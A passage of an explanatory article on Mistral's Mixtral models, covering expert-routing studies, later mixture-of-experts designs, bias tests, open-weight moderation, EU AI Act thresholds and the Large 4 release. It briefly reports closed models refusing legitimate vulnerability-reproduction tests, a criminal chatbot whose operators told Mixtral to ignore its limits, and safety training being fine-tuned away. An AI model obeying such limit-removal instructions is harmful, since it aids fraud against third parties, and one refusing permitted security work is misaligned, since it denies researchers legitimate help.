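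However, the team trained OLMoE with this penalty, at the same weight that Cai and colleagues list for Mixtral, and OLMoE still developed strong preferences. The penalty alone therefore cannot explain the difference. Mixtral's experts probably came from upcycling, but its effect on the routing remains unproven. A proper test would compare the routing of two models that differ only in how their training began.

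### Which experts the answers depend on

Routing counts show how often a model uses an expert, but not how much its answers depend on that expert. Removing a constantly used expert may barely affect performance, and an expert used equally for two tasks may matter for only one of them. Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) measured this dependence in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* by removing experts from Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and testing the reduced model.

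Removing one expert at a time can mislead. Suppose that either of two experts is enough to earn ten points on a test. Removing one costs nothing while the other remains, so both would seem useless. Dixit and colleagues instead used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. It adds the experts one by one in some order, records how much the score changes when each joins, and averages over all possible orders:

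$$\gamma_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[V(S_i(R)\cup\{i\}) - V(S_i(R))\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of experts, $R$ is an order, $S_i(R)$ is the set of experts that come before expert $i$ in that order, and $V$ is the score of the model with only the listed experts. In the example, each expert joins first half the time, so each gets five points. Mixtral has 256 experts across its 32 layers, too many to try every order. The team sampled 1,000 orders and compressed the model to four bits per parameter. Even so, the calculation took almost nine days on one A100 processor.

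The tests were small. For arithmetic, the model added and subtracted 30 pairs of seven-digit numbers and multiplied 30 pairs of four-digit numbers. For language identification, it named the language of 75 sentences, 15 each in English, French, German, Spanish and Italian. For factual recall, it gave the capitals of a list of countries.

Early layers mattered for all three kinds of task. Arithmetic also depended heavily on the middle layers, while recalling capitals depended mostly on the first and last layers and very little on the middle ones. Language identification relied mainly on the first few layers and moderately on the middle ones.

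Dixit and colleagues then checked whether the same experts mattered for different tasks. In layers 0 to 5, they largely did. In layers 6 to 31, an expert's contribution to addition still predicted its contribution to subtraction, but was a much weaker predictor of its contribution to naming capitals. The team concludes that the deeper experts are highly specialised by domain.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Arithmetic relies on the middle layers and factual recall on the last ones, so contributions across layers 6 to 31 would differ between the two tasks even if all eight experts within each layer were interchangeable. The arithmetic prompts also consist largely of digits, and the experts may be responding to digits rather than to arithmetic as a subject. The results are therefore compatible with the even routing that Jiang and colleagues found. The averaging adds another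 uncertainty, because about half the other experts are typically missing when an expert is added. Many of those reduced models must have worked badly, so the values only partly describe the full model.

The effects of removing experts are easier to interpret. Removing one expert in the second layer cut average accuracy on the tasks by 16%, from 87.8%, whereas removing the other seven in that layer made little difference. The team also ranked all 256 experts by their contribution to arithmetic and tested removals on GSM8K, where the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts cut accuracy by 14%. Removing a single high-ranked expert lowered accuracy about as much, and without the top 40 the model solved none of the problems. The 70 lowest-ranked experts hold about 12 billion parameters, so more than a quarter of the model's stored parameters contributed fairly little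 to these problems.

### Finer patterns in newer models

Two studies from late 2026 suggest that researchers had been looking for specialisation at the wrong scale. Neither ran its main tests on Mixtral, so they offer only possible explanations of its behaviour.

In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) studied OLMoE-1B-7B and gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a token's vector into a few active features out of many thousands. A feature typically responds to one recognisable pattern, such as a type of word or a topic. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 topics.

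An expert's 20 features would all fall under one topic if it covered a single narrow subject, and under about 16.6 topics if they were a random assortment. In the deepest layer tested, the average was 10.8 topics for OLMoE and 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b. One expert, for example, responded both to C and C++ preprocessor directives and to herbs and spices. A count above one is not surprising, since a broad subject such as medicine could reasonably spread over several of the 50 topics, but eleven is closer to a random assortment than to a single subject.

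Lasy and colleagues argue that combining unrelated subjects in one expert is useful. Code and cookery rarely occur together, so one expert can store what it needs for both with little interference. They add that load balancing may encourage this mixing, because a small training batch contains only a few subjects and the load-balancing penalty still pushes the router to spread those tokens over all the experts.

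They also tested whether descriptions based on these features could predict an expert's use in new text. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. The descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. A list of each expert's most frequent tokens, similar to Mistral's analysis, scored 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. People can partly describe the routing pattern, but each expert's description needs several unrelated entries.

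Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, went down to single neurons in six models, including OLMoE and several from Alibaba's Qwen series. They scored neuron $i$ of expert $e$ by the size of its effect on the layer's output over a set of texts:

$$I_i^e = \sqrt{\sum_t \left[p^e(t)\,a_i^e(t)\right]^2}\;\lVert w_i^e \rVert$$

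For each token $t$, $p^e(t)$ is the share the router gives the expert, which is zero if the expert is not chosen, and $a_i^e(t)$ is the neuron's activation. The last factor is the length of the neuron's output weight vector.

The texts covered chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, with separate groups for some multiple-choice and free-form tasks. The team split each group in half and selected the top 6.25% of neurons in every layer for each half. Two halves of the same group shared 58 to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model, while different groups shared 15 to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%. These models therefore have neurons that matter mainly for particular subjects.

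Those neurons are spread unevenly across experts that serve several subjects. For a typical subject, 13 to 23% of the experts held an unusually large share of its exclusive neurons, together containing 66 to 83% of the total. The routers also favoured these experts by 4 to 26 percentage points more when processing that subject than when processing other text.

Zhou and colleagues argue that this mixing explains why Mistral's counts showed no clear pattern. For that to be true, the mixing would have to be more thorough in Mixtral than in their six models, with each subject's neurons spread almost evenly over the experts. That is possible, since a Mixtral expert has 14,336 neurons and an OLMoE expert only 1,024. Qwen1.5-MoE had the smallest routing preference in the study, 4 points. Muennighoff and colleagues describe the Qwen team's early mixture-of-experts models as upcycled. The weak preference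 is consistent with the upcycling explanation, but one such model cannot establish the cause.

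## What followed: later models, derivatives and safety

Mixtures of experts became common after Mixtral, but most later models did not copy its design. Mistral had combined ideas from papers published in 2017 and 2020, which other developers were also using. Mixtral's direct effects are more modest than this wider trend and easier to document. Mistral also gave up control of the models by releasing them openly, which matters for safety and for how the law treats them.

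### Code, fine-tuned models and research

Mixtral's router may send forty tokens in a batch to one expert and three to another, and ordinary matrix routines handle such uneven groups badly. Mistral therefore submitted changes to vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, that connected it to MegaBlocks, a library based on a method others had invented. Jiang and colleagues explain that MegaBlocks turns the experts' work into one large sparse matrix multiplication, in which each expert can take a different number of tokens.

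The licence allowed anyone to continue training the models. Nous Research, an American group, released Nous Hermes 2 Mixtral, a chat model based on 8x7B, in January 2024. Hugging Face and its partners trained Zephyr 141B from 8x22B within days of the download link appearing. The developer Eric Hartford made Dolphin, a version of 8x7B, more compliant by filtering the training data.

Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mixtral-8x22B-Instruct-v0.1* on Hugging Face lists five fine-tuned versions of that model, five merges with other models and seven compressed copies. These counts are low for a well-known model, but they exclude private copies and uploads whose makers did not name it as the parent model.

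The open weights also helped researchers, who could compare the experts' weights or remove single experts to see what the model could no longer do. Developers of closed models do not give the access this requires.

### Smaller experts and a different layout

Three days after the Mixtral paper, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a design that later models resemble more closely than they do Mixtral's. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, argued that when a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each expert receives such varied text that it must store unrelated kinds of knowledge, and several experts learn the same common knowledge, which wastes parameters. Mixtral's even routing and similar experts fit this description, although the paper's baseline was GShard, not Mixtral.

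The first remedy is to cut each expert into *m* smaller ones and choose *m* times as many, which leaves the stored parameters and the arithmetic unchanged. Applied to Mixtral 8x7B with *m* = 4, this would turn eight experts with 14,336 neurons each into 32 experts with 3,584 each, and the router would pick eight instead of two. The number of possible combinations in a layer would rise from 28 to over ten million:

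$$\binom{8}{2} = 28 \qquad \binom{32}{8} = 10{,}518{,}300$$

The second remedy is to add shared experts, which process every token without involving the router. They can hold common knowledge, so the other experts need not duplicate it. DeepSeekMoE 16B has two shared experts and 64 small routed experts in nearly every layer. It uses six of the routed experts for each token, which allows about 75 million combinations.

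Dai and colleagues tested the design on models of about two billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The GShard version used two of 16 experts. With equal total and active parameters, DeepSeekMoE scored 54.8% on HellaSwag to GShard's 50.5%, and 16.6% on TriviaQA to GShard's 10.2%. GShard matched it only with experts 1.5 times as large. When they replaced DeepSeekMoE's shared expert with one more routed expert, prediction error on text rose from 1.808 to 2.414, so the shared expert had evidently learned something the others lacked.

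These were small models, and the advantage was less uniform at a larger scale. DeepSeekMoE 16B roughly matched DeepSeek's dense 7B model with 40% of the computation, but it scored 45.0% on MMLU, compared with 48.2% for the dense model. The study also does not show how Mixtral would have performed with smaller experts. The work is unlikely to have been a response to Mixtral, because it included training on two trillion tokens and so had probably begun before Mixtral's weights appeared in December.

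### What other developers took from Mixtral

*Introducing DBRX*, published by the American data company Databricks in March 2024, compares the model's design with Mixtral's. DBRX has 16 experts per layer and uses four for each token. This gives 1,820 possible combinations of experts, 65 times as many as in Mixtral. Databricks reported that this improved quality, though the announcement does not give figures for that effect alone. The company acknowledged that Mixtral, being smaller, could process more tokens per second.

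xAI's Grok-1 looks more like a copy, because it also uses two of eight experts. But xAI said that Grok-1's pre-training ended in October 2023, before Mistral had released Mixtral. The shared layout is better explained by the earlier research that both companies could read.

Alibaba's Qwen team gave the clearest acknowledgement of Mixtral's influence when it announced Qwen1.5-MoE, crediting "the surge in interest sparked by Mixtral" with giving momentum to research on mixture-of-experts models. But Qwen chose 60 small experts per layer, a layout closer to DeepSeek's than to Mixtral's. Mixtral therefore influenced Qwen's decision to build a mixture of experts more than the details of the architecture.

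Mistral also later moved to using a smaller share of a model's parameters for each token. Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 3* (2025) describes a "granular" mixture of experts that uses 41 billion of its 675 billion parameters per token. The company's *Introducing Mistral Large 4* (October 2026) reports 49 billion active parameters out of a trillion. According to Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, Large 4 routes each token to four of 128 experts and also has a shared expert, a feature of DeepSeekMoE that Mixtral lacked.

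| Model | Release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 billion | 12.9 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | January 2024 | 16.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 17% |
| DBRX | March 2024 | 132 billion | 36 billion | 27% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141 billion | 39 billion | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675 billion | 41 billion | 6% |
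| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1 trillion | 49 billion | 5% |

Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, notes that Large 4 has 52 billion active parameters if its input and output tables are counted, as they are for the Mixtral models. That is still 5% of the total. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, places it in a trend among very large open models towards more total capacity with only a fraction in use.

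Large 4 stores more than 20 times as many parameters as Mixtral 8x7B but uses only about four times as many per token, so its memory requirements have grown more than its computation. The standard version needs eight of Nvidia's B300 processors, according to documentation that Cornelißen cites, so far fewer people can run it on their own hardware. Operators gain some speed at moderate batch sizes. If routing were random, eight tokens in a batch would need about 90% of the experts in a Mixtral layer, but only 22% of the routed experts in a Large 4 layer.

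### Bias tests and the moderation notice

Mistral published results from two bias tests for Mixtral 8x7B. The first, BBQ, consists of hand-written questions about nine social categories, including age, religion and disability. Each question has three possible answers, and a model that relies on a stereotype will often choose a wrong one. Mixtral answered 56.0% correctly and Llama 2 70B 51.5%. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as less bias, but accuracy also depends on how well a model understands the questions. BBQ includes a separate bias score for this reason, which the Mixtral paper does not report.

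The second test, BOLD, has 23,679 prompts that mention people or groups, and software scores how positive the model's continuations are. A higher average means more positive text, and a lower standard deviation means the model treats the groups within a category more alike.

| BOLD category | Llama 2 70B, average ± standard deviation | Mixtral 8x7B, average ± standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.293 ± 0.073 | 0.323 ± 0.045 |
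| Profession | 0.218 ± 0.073 | 0.243 ± 0.087 |
| Religious ideology | 0.188 ± 0.133 | 0.144 ± 0.089 |
| Political ideology | 0.149 ± 0.140 | 0.186 ± 0.146 |
| Race | 0.232 ± 0.049 | 0.232 ± 0.052 |

Mixtral was more positive in three categories, less positive on religion and equally positive on race. Its standard deviation was lower for gender and religion but slightly higher for the other three. In the paper's text, Mistral fairly describes the variation as similar, but in the caption beside these results it describes Mixtral's as lower. In the introduction, Mistral also credits the instruct model with reduced bias, although it ran the tests on the base model, according to the section on them.

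Neither test measures whether a model will help with a dangerous or criminal request. About such requests, Mistral AI gave developers only a notice at launch that they could ban some outputs with a prompt or further training. Without such a prompt, it said, the model "will just follow whatever instructions are given".

The case for leaving moderation to deployers, the people and companies that run the model, is that they know what their application is for. A children's tutor and a tool for analysing malware need different limits. Mistral made a version of this argument for Large 4 in 2026, saying that a provider's refusals can block legitimate research into software flaws. It cited a test in which a model must reproduce a real flaw and then repair it, and on which several leading closed models scored near zero because they refused.

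A voluntary prompt, however, restrains only people who choose to use it. Someone who downloads the weights to commit fraud is the deployer, and will not write a prompt against fraud. Built-in refusals do not solve this either, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune safety training away, as Maier points out. But that takes some effort and skill, and many people will not bother. Refusals also protect the users of a product whose developer never thought about moderation. Mistral could have set cautious defaults and let deployers change them, so the need for flexibility does not by itself justify a model that follows every instruction.

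### A withdrawn derivative and a criminal chatbot

Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2, whose largest version they had trained from 8x22B, on 15 April 2024, five days after Mistral posted that model's weights. They soon withdrew it, explaining that they had accidentally missed a toxicity test that Microsoft required before release, but other people had already copied the files, and those copies stayed online. The missed test is not evidence that WizardLM-2 was unusually toxic, but the episode shows that a developer has very little time to correct a mistake after an open release.

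In 2025, researchers at the security company Cato Networks reported that a chatbot sold to criminals was running on Mixtral. Its operators had instructed the model to ignore ordinary limits. Mistral's notice had openly described the weakness they exploited, which is that the model follows whatever instructions it receives.

The finding shows that criminals used Mixtral, but not how much harm it added. That would depend on how many people used the chatbot, what they achieved with it and what they would have used otherwise. The same researchers found a similar chatbot that ran on Grok through xAI's online service, so at least some sellers had an alternative to open weights. However, a company can close an abusive account on its own service, while Mistral cannot switch off a downloaded copy of Mixtral.

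### Below the EU's threshold

Negotiators for the European Union reached a political deal on the AI Act late on 8 December 2023, the day Mistral posted the link to 8x7B. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications. Providers of such models have extra duties, including testing them and reporting serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

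Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token: two to compute the model's prediction and four to work out how to change the parameters. The number of training tokens needed to reach the threshold is therefore

$$T = \frac{10^{25}}{6 \times \text{active parameters}}$$

Reaching the threshold would have taken about 129 trillion training tokens for 8x7B and 43 trillion for 8x22B. Mistral has not disclosed how many it used, but Databricks trained DBRX, a model similar in size to 8x22B and released the same spring, on 12 trillion. With that many tokens, 8x22B would have needed 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a quarter of the threshold, and 8x7B less than a tenth, so both models were almost certainly below it.

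The rule is based on training computation, so a sparse model counts the same as a much smaller dense one. A dense model with the same 141 billion parameters as 8x22B, trained on 12 trillion tokens, would have just crossed the threshold.

Article 53(2) of the Act also exempts providers of open-source models from preparing the technical documentation otherwise required for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption applies if the licence allows people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if the provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The provider must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

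The Apache licence would have met the exemption's licence condition for both Mixtral models. Mistral would still have had to publish the data summary, though, and it said less about its training data than about anything else. These duties took effect in August 2025, after Mistral had stopped offering either model.

### Retirement, and a more cautious release

Mistral AI retired both Mixtral models in March 2025, but this did not end access to them as it would for a closed model, because the company could not recall the weights or cancel their licence. A copy of the 8x22B Instruct model card saved in September 2026 shows 24,702 downloads in one month. This confirms that the files were still easy to get, but it does not measure how many people still use the model, since automated systems may account for many of the downloads.

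Mistral released Large 4 more gradually than Mixtral, whose weights it had made public before any explanation of them. It opened a preview of Large 4 through its own service on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). During those three weeks, security companies, selected partners and state authorities tested a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, while Mistral continued to train the model.

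The licence is stricter too. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, as Microsoft noted, but Large 4 has a modified version of the MIT licence, another permissive software licence. People may use, change and redistribute the model, including commercially. However, a company that sells access to hosted models, or has an affiliate that does, needs a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Cornelißen notes that it is unclear whether this requirement covers products that let customers write their own prompts freely. The restriction protects Mistral's hosting business but does little to prevent misuse.

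It also casts doubt on whether Large 4 qualifies for the AI Act's exemption, and the model may be too large anyway. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors, for roughly two months according to Franzen. Each processor can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 20 to 40% of that rate, two months of training would take 1 to 2 × 10²⁵ operations. This rough estimate puts Large 4 at or above the threshold that the Mixtral models were well below.

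Mistral also published refusal rates this time. *Mistral Large 4 (Le Chonk) is now open weight* reports that the model refused an average of 96.6% of malicious cyber requests across three public tests, compared with 95% for the preview, 94% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Mistral took these measurements itself, and they cover only one kind of misuse. They also apply only to the model as released, before anyone has fine-tuned it to refuse less.

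Mistral said it had seen signs during the preview that the model could make it easier to attack other people's systems, and it plans to tighten the safeguards over the following months. It can apply those changes directly to its own service, but as Cornelißen points out, people who run the weights themselves will get the changes only if they install a new version.
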